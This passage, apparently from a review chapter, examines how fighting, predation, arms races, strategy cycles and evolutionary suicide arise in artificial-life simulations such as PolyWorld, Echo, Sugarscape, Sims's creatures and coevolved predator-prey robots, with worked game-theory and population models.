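The rules of Core War define success as the destruction of rivals, so Digital Red Queen cannot show that aggression arises by itself. It can show which traits help a program succeed under those rules, and one of the most useful was being hard to kill. On average, the fittest warriors started many processes and used little of the memory. Among warriors with few processes, those that spread more widely through the memory did better. Kumar and colleagues cautioned that this comparison averages scores earned against different opponents, so it is only a rough guide. It still suggests that selection improved defence at least as much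 as attack, as expected when the scoring formula rewards every extra step a program survives.

Tierra is better evidence that harm can emerge, because Ray did not reward programs for hurting one another and prevented them from overwriting each other. Hyper-parasites still evolved that disabled parasites by seizing their processors. Selection favoured this because the seized processors made more copies of the hyper-parasites, and the parasites' extinction was a by-product.

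A different scoring rule in Core War could separate attacks made to gain a larger share of the score from attacks made to remove a threat. If each living warrior received a fixed 1/T per step in a match of T steps, two warriors that left each other alone would both score 1, and killing the other would add nothing. An attack could then help a warrior only by removing a threat. Kumar and colleagues used the shared score in all their experiments, so their results do not show how much of the fighting would remain without it.

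## Combat and predation in the simulated worlds of the 1990s

Programs in Core War and Tierra compete for memory and processor time. In the 1990s, researchers also built simulated worlds in which agents move around, use up energy and die if they cannot replace it. In PolyWorld, Echo and Sugarscape, agents could live by killing others and taking what they had, but the designers differed in how much of the fighting they left to evolution.

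### PolyWorld

PolyWorld is a flat world in which food appears at random and simulated organisms see, move, eat, mate and fight. In *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, Yaeger tried to find out whether complex survival strategies could emerge in PolyWorld without anyone programming them.

A neural network, a set of connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells, controls each organism. It receives a strip of coloured pixels showing the view ahead, the organism's current health and a random number. Seven output neurons control eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, the width of the view and the brightness of the front of the body. Genes set the organism's size, strength and top speed, and the layout of its network. Organisms do not inherit the strengths of the connections, which start at random values and change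 with use.

Every action and every neuron uses energy. An organism regains energy by eating food that it overlaps, and it keeps this energy in two stores. An attack drains only the first store, health, and kills the victim when health reaches zero. The body then becomes a piece of food containing the energy left in the second store. The second store always holds at least as much as the first, so a victim killed by an attack can still provide plenty of energy when eaten.

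To attack, an organism must overlap its victim and activate its fight neuron above a threshold. The damage is the product of that activation, a constant set by the experimenter, and the attacker's health, strength and size. An organism with twice the strength does twice the damage, but uses twice the energy in everything it does. To mate, two organisms must overlap and both activate their mating neurons. The child gets a mixture of their genes, with mutations, and some energy from each parent.

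The first organisms had random genes, and many populations could not maintain their numbers. When that happened, the program bred replacements from the organisms that scored best for eating, mating, moving, living out their lifespan and dying with energy in reserve. Fighting earned no points, although a kill could help an organism eat. Once a population could sustain itself by mating, the program stopped creating organisms and the scores no longer mattered. Yaeger programmed the ability to fight and the food value of a corpse, but he did not program when organisms should attack.

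Some evolved populations hardly needed their eyes. "Frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead, always trying to eat and mate, and bumped into enough food and partners to survive. "Edge runners" circled the border of the world, where they met mates and ate those that had died along the way. "Indolent cannibals" stayed close to their parents and offspring, and mated with, fought, killed and ate one another.

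Yaeger concluded that the main benefit of the cannibal colonies was a ready supply of mates rather than food, because the colonies still appeared when he removed the food that dead organisms normally leave behind. They had been most common in early runs, in which parents gave no energy to their young, so each birth added new energy to the world. After Yaeger corrected this, the colonies appeared only occasionally, near corners where organisms that steered badly got stuck.

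The test explains why the organisms stayed together better than why they fought. Without corpses to eat, a killer gained no food and lost a possible mate. When the population was at the program's limit, a death could make room for a birth, but another pair's offspring could fill it. Comparing how many offspring the more and less aggressive organisms had would show whether attacking helped them reproduce, but Yaeger reported no such count.

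Another population, the "dervishes", evolved in a world with deadly edges and survived by turning rapidly. An organism's body looks redder the more active its fight neuron is, so Yaeger could see waves of stronger and weaker fighting pass through the dervishes. Neighbours mostly fought to the same degree. He thought this suggested Tit-for-Tat, a strategy of treating others as they have just treated you. But neighbours may also behave alike because they are close relatives with similar networks.

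In several PolyWorld simulations, organisms that were attacked sped away or fought back. Fighting only when attacked saves energy and resembles Retaliator in the 1973 simulation. These are PolyWorld's best examples of evolved responses to aggression, but Yaeger identified them by watching the organisms. The organisms can detect an attack only from their falling health or from what they see. Some sped up in response to visual stimuli in general, which could look like fleeing if the stimulus was an attacker. In *Polyworld Movies*, a list of video clips, Yaeger describes the clip of a fleeing organism as very early and of very poor quality.

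### Echo

John Holland designed Echo as a general model of ecosystems, and its agents have no neural networks. *The Ecology of Echo* (Hraber, Jones and Forrest, 1997) describes a version in which an agent's genome is made of letters that are also the resources it needs. The agent stores spare letters in a reservoir. In the paper's experiments, it copies itself, with occasional mutations, once the reservoir holds twice as many of each letter as its genome does. It gets letters from its surroundings, by trading with other agents and by killing them. A tax that represents metabolism takes letters away at random times, and an agent that does not have enough letters for the tax dies.

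Other agents can see some of an agent's genes, called tags, but not the conditions that determine whom it will deal with. Agent A attacks agent B if A's combat condition matches the start of B's offence tag. An agent with the condition *b* attacks any agent whose offence tag begins with *b*, and an agent with an empty condition attacks everyone. Each side's chance of winning depends on how well its offence tag matches the other's defence tag. The winner gets every letter in the loser's genome and reservoir.

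The victim may flee first, with a probability equal to its chance of losing. If p is the attacker's chance of winning, the attack kills the victim with probability p(1 − p) and the attacker with probability (1 − p)². An attacker that would win three quarters of its fights thus kills in 19% of its attacks and dies in 6%. If a kill is worth V and the attacker's own death costs it C, attacking pays when

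p(1 − p)V > (1 − p)²C, or p > C/(V + C).

With V = 4 and C = 10, the threshold is 71%, the same as in the earlier fights without escape. Fleeing therefore makes deaths rarer but doesn't change which attacks are worthwhile.

Echo's rules make fighting easier to start than trading. The program checks for combat first, and combat requires only one agent's condition to match the other's tag, whereas trade requires both agents' conditions to match. With four resources and one-letter genes, a random agent's combat condition matches another agent's tag a quarter of the time, but both trading conditions match only a sixteenth of the time.

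Hraber and colleagues designed the starting agents in their experiments so that flies attacked caterpillars, ants attacked flies, and ants and caterpillars traded with each other. Mutation and mating could then change these relationships. As a control, they ran a version in which coin tosses decided whether two agents fought, traded or mated. They ran each version 20 times for each combination of four world sizes and two durations.

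After 10,000 cycles, the number of distinct genomes scaled with the world's area to the power 0.93 in the original and 0.70 in the control, compared with about 0.25 for species in nature. The comparison was unusually careful for such worlds and showed that the matching rules affected diversity. But the control changed fighting, trading and mating together, so it could not isolate the effect of fighting. Hraber and colleagues mentioned that Echo might be used to study arms races, but did not test for them.

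Smith and Bedau looked more closely at what the agents did in *Is Echo a Complex Adaptive System?* (2000). They used a revised version of Echo in which a separate interaction tag determined whom an agent attacked, while offence and defence tags affected only who won. They generated thousands of runs from random agents and described five in detail, each at a different mutation rate. Although the rules favoured fighting, nearly identical agents spent long periods of these runs trading a single resource with one another.

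At the higher mutation rates, bursts of fighting interrupted the trading. In one run, fighting broke out after about 43,600 cycles, lasted some 600 cycles and wrecked the population. None of the main fighting genotypes lasted more than 20 cycles. Each had a combat condition that matched its own interaction tag, so its copies attacked one another. Bacteria that make toxins avoid this problem because they are immune to them.

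A run with twice the mutation rate had seven such outbreaks. After the last one, agents appeared with a two-letter combat condition, which could not match the one-letter interaction tags around them. These agents could no longer attack their neighbours, so fighting became less likely.

In the same run, Smith and Bedau saw "a sort of arms race" in which offence tags reached four letters and defence tags three. The evidence for an arms race is weak. The rules gave extra points for a longer tag, so the programmers had already decided what counted as an improvement. The tags reached their final lengths by cycle 30,000, although fighting broke out twice more after that. Smith and Bedau also did not test later agents against earlier ones.

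A defence tag can change for reasons unrelated to defence. In another run, a new defence tag spread through a population that never fought. The tag contained one more copy of the scarce letter that the agents traded, so agents with the tag needed more of that letter to copy themselves and did so less often. Copying was dangerous because it used up reserves, and an agent died if its reserves could not cover one copy of its genome when the tax fell due. Agents with more of the traded letter in their genomes therefore tended to live longer.

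### Sugarscape

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell presented Sugarscape in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996) to study how simple individual behaviour produces social patterns. Kehoe (2015), in *The Specification of Sugarscape*, calls it the first large-scale simulation of this kind. Agents live on a grid whose opposite edges join, and each site holds at most one agent. They see a limited distance in four directions, collect sugar and consume some at every step. An agent dies when it runs out of sugar or reaches its maximum age.

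Each agent has a string of 0s and 1s, and whichever is more common determines whether it belongs to the red or the blue tribe. *Sugar Scapes* (2024) sets out how children inherit these strings. Where the parents have the same digit, the child has it too, and where they differ, a coin toss decides. The source also gives the combat rule:

1. The agent considers every site it can see in the four directions, except those occupied by its own tribe or by richer members of another tribe.
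2. It adds the sugar at each site to the occupant's wealth, counting that wealth only up to a cap.
3. It rules out sites where it would be open to retaliation, then moves to the nearest of those with the highest total and collects the reward.

If another agent occupies the chosen site, the attacker kills it. The attack never fails and never injures the attacker. The attacker's only risk is a later attack by an enemy richer than it has become, since agents do not attack anyone richer than themselves.

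The reward cap affects both the temptation to attack and the risk of retaliation. Suppose an agent with 20 sugar can move to a safe, empty site with 4 sugar or kill an enemy with 15 that stands on a site with 1. Another enemy, with 28 sugar, could strike it at the second site. The rule then gives these results:

| Cap on plunder | Reward for killing | Attacker's wealth afterwards | Attacks if it fears retaliation? | Attacks if it does not? |
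|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 23 | No | No |
| 5 | 6 | 26 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 11 | 31 | Yes | Yes |

With plunder capped at 2, the agent gains more from moving to the empty site than from killing. With a cap of 5, only the threat of retaliation prevents the attack. With a cap of 10, the plunder makes the attacker richer than the enemy that might have retaliated, which removes the threat. Raising the cap can therefore lead to attacks that the threat of retaliation would otherwise prevent, especially by agents that are already rich.

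These changes come from the programmer's settings, not from evolution. Every agent follows the same combat rule, and no mutation can make an agent more or less willing to attack. Children inherit traits such as vision and metabolism, so selection could favour agents that see more victims or need less sugar. Even this selection is impossible in runs that replace each dead agent with one that has random traits, because successful agents pass nothing on.

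### What made attacking pay

In each of these worlds, the designer made a dead rival valuable. The worlds differ in what a killer gains and risks, and in what selection can change:

| | Gain from a kill | Risk to the attacker | What can evolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PolyWorld** | Food that any organism nearby can eat | Wasted energy and injury if the victim fights back | When and how hard to fight |
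| **Echo** | All the victim's resources | Death | Whom to attack, and the tags that affect who wins |
| **Sugarscape** | The site's sugar and the victim's wealth up to a cap | A later attack by a richer enemy | Vision and metabolism, but not the combat rule |

A killer in these worlds can profit directly, so attacks do not require spite. Yaeger suggested a future experiment comparing attacks on more and less closely related organisms, which could have shown whether organisms spared their kin.

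Removing the gain from a kill is the most direct test of whether it drives the fighting. Yaeger did this in his test with corpses, and the cannibal colonies still formed. A similar test in Echo would return the loser's letters to the environment instead of giving them to the winner. If agents still evolved to attack, feeding on victims could not be the reason. Neither Hraber and colleagues nor Smith and Bedau tried this.

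In Sugarscape, agents would still have a reason to kill if the cap on plunder were set to zero. An agent would attack a poorer enemy standing on the richest safe site it could see, because killing the enemy is the only way to take the site. Comparing runs with and without a cap of zero would therefore separate killing for wealth from killing for territory.

Predators' restraint can also come from the simulation's settings. Hraber and colleagues describe a study with Gecko, a modified Echo in which genomes did not change. A food chain of three species lasted only if the herbivores and carnivores could choose nutritious prey and the carnivores had few opportunities to attack. The experimenters imposed that limit on attacks, so the result does not show that selection would make predators attack less.

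### Animal names and unrepeated runs

Yaeger thought observers were less likely to mistake simulated organisms for animals than to mistake animals for people, which would free them from preconceptions. But names such as "indolent cannibals" bring the preconceptions back, since they suggest that the organisms kill to eat. He also pointed out that some apparently purposeful behaviour had simple causes. For example, organisms gathered at walls and corners partly because these blocked their movement.

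He reported behaviour only from simulations in which a population came to sustain itself, and he had not analysed the genetic differences between the types he named. He kept changing the program while he collected results, and he acknowledged that even he would find many of the early runs difficult to reproduce exactly. The source code and starting conditions for the later runs were public, so others could try to repeat those.

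Smith and Bedau tested earlier claims about Echo and noted that their results were somewhat at odds with those of Hraber and colleagues. They never found the lasting web of ants, flies and caterpillars that Holland had hoped would evolve. But their study did not repeat the earlier work exactly. Besides the new combat rules, agents in their version could not collect resources released by deaths and taxes, and the runs they described in detail had only one site. In other runs they varied the number of sites and other settings without seeing richer behaviour, but they analysed only a fraction of those runs closely.

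Sugarscape is hard to replicate because its published rules leave gaps. Kehoe found, for example, that the formal mating rule omits the requirement that parents have at least as much sugar as they started with. The original program moved agents one at a time in random order, and moving them all at once can produce different results. In combat, a victim may escape if it moves before its attacker, but if all agents move at once, two may choose the same victim. Kehoe specified the rules formally so that researchers could compare their versions, but let researchers choose how to settle such conflicts.

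Later versions of Sugarscape often include only part of the model. The Centre for Interdisciplinary Science's manual for one version, *Complex Systems-Sugarscape*, lists eight preset experiments on subjects such as trade, loans and disease, but none is named for combat.

Designing agents in less detail would build less of the outcome into the model. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* proposes worlds in which the agents themselves emerge by adaptation, but acknowledges that its method does not address predators and prey.

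## Arms races and cycles in coevolved robots and virtual creatures, from 1994

Smith and Bedau saw what looked like an arms race in Echo, but they never tested later agents against earlier ones. Such tests mattered more to the researchers who bred virtual creatures and robots in the 1990s, because they hoped that competition would keep producing better designs without further help. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs had argued in 1979 that an arms race between species may turn into runaway escalation, but that one side might instead drive the other extinct, one or both might reach an optimum and stop, or the race might cycle endlessly.

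Coevolution appealed to engineers because it promised to help them evolve robots for hard tasks. Nearly all random robots score zero on such a task, which leaves no differences for selection to act on. An opponent that evolves at the same time starts out equally inept, so the task becomes harder only as the robots improve. In *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, Reynolds evolved programs that steered simulated vehicles in a game of tag and scored each program against several others from the same population. The programs played very poorly at first, and he reported that better and better strategies emerged as they exploited each other's weaknesses.

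### Two creatures and a cube

Karl Sims presented a more elaborate contest at the same conference in 1994. His creatures were made of jointed rigid blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Their genes specified the body and the network that drove its joints, so selection could change the two together. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight simulated seconds to gain control of it. Tall creatures had to start further back, because otherwise they could win by falling over onto the cube.

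If d₁ and d₂ are the creatures' final distances from the cube, measured from the nearest part of each body, the first creature's score is

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂).

A creature that ends 1 unit from the cube while its rival ends 3 units away scores 1.5, and the rival scores 0.5. If the first creature also shoves its rival back to a distance of 9, its score rises to 1.8. It would also score 1.8 if it left the rival at 3 and ended a third of a unit from the cube. The two scores always add up to 2, so a creature gains what its opponent loses. When both touched the cube, Sims gave the advantage to the one that surrounded it more.

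Sims typically kept 300 creatures and let the best fifth survive each generation. Testing every creature against every other would have taken 44,850 contests per generation, far too many to run. Pairing them at random took only 150, but a creature's score then depended heavily on which opponent it happened to get. Sims found the results most interesting when he tested every creature against the previous generation's best, usually from a second species that bred separately.

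Some creatures crawled or rolled to the cube, and others fell forward and landed on it. Contests varied more when both species could reach the cube. Some creatures pushed their opponents away, and one nudged the cube aside and pinned down a smaller rival. Others covered the cube with their bodies to block access. In a final competition among the best creatures from different runs, the narrow winner used one of its two arms to bat the cube sideways and the other to catch it.

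The scoring formula encouraged the blocking and shoving because a creature's score rose with its opponent's distance from the cube. In the two-species runs, opponents did not compete for the same places in the next generation, so a creature gained no offspring merely because its opponent lost some. If the score had counted only a creature's own distance, pushing the opponent away would have helped only by stopping it from interfering. Pushing also carried no risk of injury, so the contest could not show whether selection would restrain it.

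In some runs the lead changed many times, while in others one species never evolved a way to counter the other. Sims judged these runs by eye and had no simple overall measure of success. His final competition ranked designs from different runs, but it could not show whether the creatures of generation 100 would have beaten those of generation 50.

### Measuring progress against moving opponents

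If predators catch half the prey in both generation 10 and generation 100, both species may have improved equally, or neither may have improved. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after Leigh Van Valen's 1973 comparison of evolving species with the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*. A rise in the predators' success is just as ambiguous, because the prey may have become worse.

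Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way round this in 1995, while working on simulated pursuit and evasion. They saved the best individual from each generation and tested it against the best opponents from all earlier generations. In an arms race, later predators should catch nearly all the early prey. In a cycle where the champions run from A to C to B and back to A, the new A beats B, loses to C and draws with the earlier A. Its record against earlier generations' opponents therefore shows repeating stripes of wins and losses.

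A lineage can do well against past opponents without getting better against others, since it may have adapted to that particular series. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano therefore used a Master Tournament, which tests the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of every generation, including later ones. A stricter test uses opponents from a separate run, which neither the individual nor its ancestors have met.

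### Predators and prey on wheels

In *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada put two small wheeled robots in a white-walled arena 47 centimetres square. The predator had a camera with a 36-degree view and could see the black stub on top of the prey from anywhere in the arena when facing it. The prey had no camera but could move twice as fast. Each had eight infrared sensors, which could detect a wall from about 3 centimetres away but another robot from only about 1 centimetre. Simple neural networks connected the sensors to the wheels, and evolution changed only the strengths of the connections.

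A contest ended when the predator touched the prey or after 500 cycles of sensing and moving, about 35 seconds. A prey robot caught after 200 cycles scored 200/500 = 0.4, and the predator scored the remaining 0.6. Each robot's fitness was its average score over several contests. Cliff and Miller had also rewarded pursuers for getting close, but Floreano and colleagues did not, leaving strategies for catching and escaping to evolve.

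Using real robots, researchers evolved populations of 20 predators and 20 prey for 25 generations, which took about 40 hours. Each robot faced the best opponents of the last five generations. The researchers also simulated populations of 100 for 100 generations, with opponents from the last ten generations. *God Save the Red Queen! Competition in Co-Evolutionary Robotics*, a report on this type of experiment, lists obstacle avoidance, straight navigation and visual tracking among the abilities that soon appeared.

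By generation 13 of the physical run, the prey moved quickly around the arena and the predator attacked only when the prey was at a certain distance. By generation 20, the prey spun on the spot and dodged when the predator came near. After a miss, the predator circled tightly and attacked again, until by chance it hit the prey from one side, where the prey had no sensors. These predators found the prey so quickly that they hardly needed to avoid walls, and within a few generations they had lost the ability. The prey then went back to moving fast along the walls, and predators that missed them crashed.

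In the simulations, the two species' scores began to oscillate within 20 generations, one rising as the other fell, and neither species came to dominate even in runs of 500 generations. The Master Tournament showed no lasting improvement, and some early robots could still beat later ones.

Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, found out what was happening by examining the behaviour of successive champions. They used nearly the same simulated set-up but scored each contest simply as a catch or an escape. Four types of strategy kept returning:

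- Predators that chase tend to catch prey that stay still, because the prey's sensors have blind spots.
- Prey that keep moving fast can outrun predators that chase.
- Predators that wait in one area can catch fast prey that come too close.
- Prey that stay still are safe from predators that wait.

Each strategy in the list beats the one before it, and the first beats the last, so they form a cycle. In the best run, the prey began moving fast at generation 21, stopped 15 generations later, and started again at generations 58 and 98. Predators first adopted waiting at generation 10, dropped it after 28 generations and returned to it at generation 57. The prey usually switched first and the predators followed. The real cycle was less regular than this list, because each type of strategy included many variants and none won every time.

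### A cycle of three fighting styles

Cycles can also arise among rivals of one species. Suppose there are three styles of fighting, A, B and C, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. As in the earlier examples, the prize is worth 4 and an injury costs 10. Nobody retreats, so the winner gets 4 and the loser −10, while two animals with the same style average −3. The average payoff to A is then

f_A = −3x_A + 4x_B − 10x_C = −3 + 7(x_B − x_C),

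where x_A, x_B and x_C are the shares of the three styles. Each fight reduces the combined payoff of the two contestants by 6, so the population's average payoff is −3 whatever the mix. The replicator equation becomes

dx_A/dt = 7x_A(x_B − x_C),

dx_B/dt = 7x_B(x_C − x_A),

dx_C/dt = 7x_C(x_A − x_B).

Dividing each rate by its own share and adding the results gives zero, so the product x_A · x_B · x_C never changes. The population therefore moves round a closed loop. If it starts with 50% A and 25% each of B and C, C rises to 50%, then B does, and then A, which restores the starting mix. Each share swings between 19% and 50%.

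The average payoff stays at −3 throughout the cycle. It would also stay constant if the fighters were improving at equal rates, so a biologist who measured only the average payoff could not tell cycling from improvement.

Whether the population keeps retracing the same loop depends on what happens when two animals with the same style meet. Evenly matched rivals may fight for longer and do more harm, as the sequential assessment game predicts. If they average −5 instead of −3, a style does worse when it is common, and the population spirals inwards to a third of each style. If they share the prize peacefully and get 2 each, a common style does better and the swings widen. In a finite population, one style will then eventually die out by chance. If A disappears first, B takes over, because only A could beat it.

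### When the robots stopped going in circles

Nolfi and Floreano suspected that their robots cycled through strategies because the prey had run out of ways to improve. The prey could barely sense the predator, so they could only switch from one simple strategy to another. The researchers therefore gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view and left the breeding method unchanged. Both species then improved in the Master Tournament, although the prey usually did better.

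A more varied environment had a weaker effect. When the robots competed in five arenas with different shapes and obstacles, performance rose in some runs, but on average it rose only slightly, and only for the first 20 generations. The experiment was based on the idea that some skills, such as steering round obstacles, remain useful whatever the opponent does, so a sudden change of strategy that loses such a skill is less likely to spread.

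Specialists could still easily beat robots that had improved against opponents in general. When Nolfi and Floreano evolved new opponents against just one of the best coevolved robots from these experiments at a time, the new opponents soon reached optimal or nearly optimal performance.

Specialists were harder to breed against prey from another experiment, in which both robots carried lamps and light sensors in an arena with 13 obstacles. Most of these prey waited until the predator was about 10 centimetres away and then fled, starting a chase the predator was unlikely to win. Breeding predators from scratch against one such prey failed in eight of ten attempts, because almost none of the first predators ever caught it. Yet in nine of the ten coevolution runs, the best predators caught the best prey at least a quarter of the time. This supports the original hope that coevolution can make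 a hard task learnable, though it does not guarantee endless progress.

Nolfi and Floreano argued that if no strategy beats all the others, a population can do no better than to switch to whatever beats its current opponents, so a cycle is not necessarily a failure. Evolution might then favour genes that make switching easy, or robots that adjust to their opponents during their lifetimes. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) describes a related result with digital predators and prey. The prey explored new behaviour without steadily escalating, but still evolved more complex ways of avoiding predators. They also became better at finding food, apparently by reusing parts of the behaviour that had helped them sense and flee predators.

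### Remembering old opponents

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a remedy for cycling that they called the hall of fame. The breeder saves the best individual of every generation and tests newcomers against these old champions, which no longer reproduce or change.

The three fighting styles show why this can help. Suppose a new style, D, wins 55% of its fights against each of them, for an average payoff of 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 10 = −2.3. While nearly everyone plays A, C gets 4, so a breeder who tests newcomers only against A and keeps the top scorers will keep C and discard D. The breeder can make the same mistake when C is the champion and B scores best, and again when B is the champion and A scores best. Against equal numbers of A, B and C, however, each of the old styles averages −3, so D scores highest.

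Strict selection is part of the problem in this example. Under the replicator equation, D would slowly take over even without a hall of fame, because its payoff stays above the average. But a breeder who keeps only the best fifth of each generation may discard D long before then.

Nolfi and Floreano tried a version of the hall of fame in which each robot faced ten opponents drawn at random from all earlier generations. In the original arena, with prey that had no cameras, strategies lasted longer and both species improved steadily in the Master Tournament. These robots also did somewhat better against robots from ordinary coevolution than those robots did against each other. Testing against old champions also made cycles rarer in the Core War experiments.

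When the prey had cameras, robots bred with a hall of fame again improved more in their own Master Tournament, but this time robots from ordinary coevolution tended to beat them when the two groups met. The outcome varied a lot between runs. As the collection of old champions grows, current opponents have less influence on selection, and a population can become very good at beating past opponents rather than current ones. The Master Tournament can hide this because its opponents come from the same evolutionary history.

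In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) tried to encourage general ability without keeping old champions. They simulated 80 predators and 80 prey, and evolved ten of one species at a time against ten varied members of the other. After 100 generations, they tested the ten evolved robots and the original 80 against all 80 opponents and kept the best 80 of the 90. A robot that had improved against its ten training opponents in ways that made it worse against the other 70 was therefore likely to be discarded.

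Simione and Nolfi ran this for 150,000 generations and repeated it five times. The final predators had an average fitness of about 0.25 against prey of their own generation and 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The final prey scored about 0.75 against their contemporaries and 0.9 against the early predators. Predators kept improving against the final generation of prey until about generation 80,000, and prey kept improving against the final predators until about generation 120,000. Their movements also became more complex. Simione and Nolfi found no lasting progress in an equally long control without held-out opponents.

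The robots from the main experiment also did better against opponents from the control than against opponents from their own runs, so their progress extended beyond the kinds of opponents they had trained with. In the control, which also lacked the filter, all 80 robots evolved at once against all 80 opponents instead of ten against ten, and this may have affected the variety that survived. The experiment shows that the whole procedure can sustain progress for far longer than ordinary coevolution did, but it is less clear which part of the procedure matters most.

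These methods are also relevant to programs that learn by playing each other. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) treat competitive coevolution and self-play as two names for training agents against other adaptive agents with conflicting goals. In either case, the win rate against current opponents can rise even when strategies are cycling, so researchers need the same tests against older and unfamiliar opponents.

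### Chasing prey and fighting rivals

Experiments with predator and prey robots show more about how skills evolve than about aggression. The predator only has to touch the prey, and the prey cannot hit back. Neither robot has to choose between fighting for a prize and leaving it to a rival. Apart from the catch itself, neither can be injured in a way that lowers its score, so the experiments have no equivalent of the injuries that limit Hawks.

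The robots also compete for reproduction only with members of their own species. Catching prey raises a predator's score, but the prey's lost offspring leave no extra room for predators. By contrast, when two stags or two Hawks come from the same small population, harm to one can leave more room for the other's young. Sims's creatures compete for the same object, as such rivals do, but in the two-species runs the two species also reproduced separately.

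Contests between rivals can also produce cycles, and rivals also need to be tested against old opponents, because both findings depend on which strategy beats which. But an arms race can improve fighting ability without increasing aggression. If two rivals' weapons and armour improve together, each may still win half its fights and do no more damage than before. If weapons improve faster than armour, injuries become worse, and in the Hawk-Dove game fewer animals then escalate. Later fighters in such a population could defeat all their ancestors and still fight less often than those ancestors did.

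## Escalation that harms or extinguishes the population, from 1994

Real horns, claws and muscles take food to grow and energy to carry, but in the Hawk-Dove game weapons are no burden until an animal uses them. In 1994 Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams published *Runaway evolution to self-extinction under asymmetrical competition*, a model in which the stronger of two competitors takes more of what they compete for. Selection then keeps increasing a burdensome trait while the population shrinks. Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when selection within a population drives that population extinct.

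Evolution can harm a population because an animal's rivals are part of its environment, and when they grow stronger its environment gets worse. Darwin, however, wrote that natural selection would never produce in a being "anything injurious to itself". Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, describe how biologists long expected evolution to make populations more viable. That expectation holds most easily if the environment stays fixed while animals adapt to it.

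### How weapons thin out a population

Kisdi (1999), in *Evolutionary Branching under Asymmetric Competition*, analysed a general model of competition in which larger weapons bring victory but reduce survival or fertility. The following illustration uses a simple case with invented numbers. Every resident has weapons of size x, and the population grows until crowding balances births and deaths, at a density of

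D = g − kx.

Here g is the growth rate of an unarmed population without crowding, and k is the growth lost for each unit of weapon. A mutant with slightly larger weapons, x + δ, loses a further kδ. But it suffers less from competition, because it wins more often against each rival. This gain is βδD, where β measures how much an extra unit of weapon helps against a given density of rivals. The residents' growth rate is zero, so the mutant's is

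(βD − k)δ.

With g = 1, k = 0.1 and β = 0.5, escalation has these effects:

| Weapon size (x) | Density (D) | Mutant's gain per extra unit of weapon (βD − k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Escalation stops at a density of 0.2, when four fifths of the population has gone and no animal is better armed than its neighbours. As with overspending in contests, each increase helps an animal only until the others match it. The population would not reach zero until x = 10, but by x = 8 rivals are so scarce that the advantage of being able to beat them no longer outweighs the burden of bigger weapons.

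Now suppose the population cannot survive below a density of 0.3, perhaps because males and females no longer find each other. At x = 7 a better-armed mutant still has an advantage of 0.05 per unit, so selection pushes weapons beyond the level the population can survive. The population dies out before it reaches the density at which escalation would have stopped.

Most models of evolutionary suicide need an abrupt collapse of this kind. If density fell smoothly to zero as weapons grew, the last residents would live in an almost empty world, where a mutant too heavily armed to sustain itself even without rivals could not spread. Just before a sudden collapse, there are still plenty of rivals to beat. *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) cites a general proof from 2002 that evolutionary suicide cannot occur if the transition to extinction is continuous.

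Even without such a threshold, a population can die out by chance. Kisdi's paper cites Matsuda and Abrams for two ways this can happen. Escalation may stop but leave the population at a density so low that a few bad years or an unlucky run of deaths could wipe it out. Or escalation may never stop. If each unit of weapon lowers the growth rate by a tenth of its current value instead of by a fixed 0.1, the mutant's gain is 0.5D − 0.1D = 0.4D, which is positive at any density. A population of 10,000 then shrinks to about 100 at x = 46 and to a single animal at x = 92. The density in the equations never reaches zero, but a real population cannot fall below one animal without going extinct.

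Disarmament can also save the population. An unarmed mutant loses nearly every contest, but weapons don't slow its growth, and each rival can do it only limited harm. If the weakest animals suffer at most twice as much from each rival as evenly matched ones do, an unarmed mutant's growth rate is about 1 − 2D, so it can invade once escalation has roughly halved the population. Kisdi notes that such invasions can produce a lasting mixture of large and small types, or cycles in which small animals repeatedly take over and escalation starts again. However, mutations that remove most of an animal's weapons in one step may be rare, and a mutation that removes only a little makes the animal lose contests and barely improves its growth.

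### When the most efficient type destroys its food

Parvinen and Dieckmann showed that a population can evolve to extinction even under optimising selection, which always increases some fixed measure of performance. Extinction therefore does not require a race for relative advantage, in which what pays depends on what everyone else is doing. Strategy cycles are impossible under optimising selection, because the type with the higher score always replaces the one with the lower.

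Their first model has consumers that feed on a living resource. Without consumers, the resource settles at a density of 1, but it dies out if it falls below 0.125. Consumers that harvest more intensively always leave more offspring, so they displace the others and harvesting intensity rises. At first the two populations settle at steady levels. As harvesting intensifies, they begin to swing. Consumers multiply and deplete the resource, then starve, and the resource recovers. At a harvesting intensity of about 0.224, the swings become too wide for the resource to recover, and both populations die out.

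The second model has no contest or food supply in it at all. The population's density in the next generation is

N² · s · e^(−N),

where s is the growth rate, which selection always raises. The squared N means that sparse populations breed badly, for example because mates are hard to find, and e^(−N) represents crowding. At s = 15, a population with a density of 2 jumps to 8.1 and then crashes to 0.29, safely above the 0.07 it needs to replace itself. At s = 21 it jumps to 11.4 and crashes to 0.03, below the minimum of 0.05, and never recovers. Parvinen and Dieckmann put the threshold at about 19.6.

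Neither model is about aggression. Vitale and Kisdi (2018), in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, credit a different 1994 paper by Matsuda and Abrams with the earliest example of evolutionary suicide, in which the prey's foraging effort evolves under the threat of predators. Fighting is therefore only one of several ways a trait that benefits its bearer can ruin a population.

### When fighting protects the food supply

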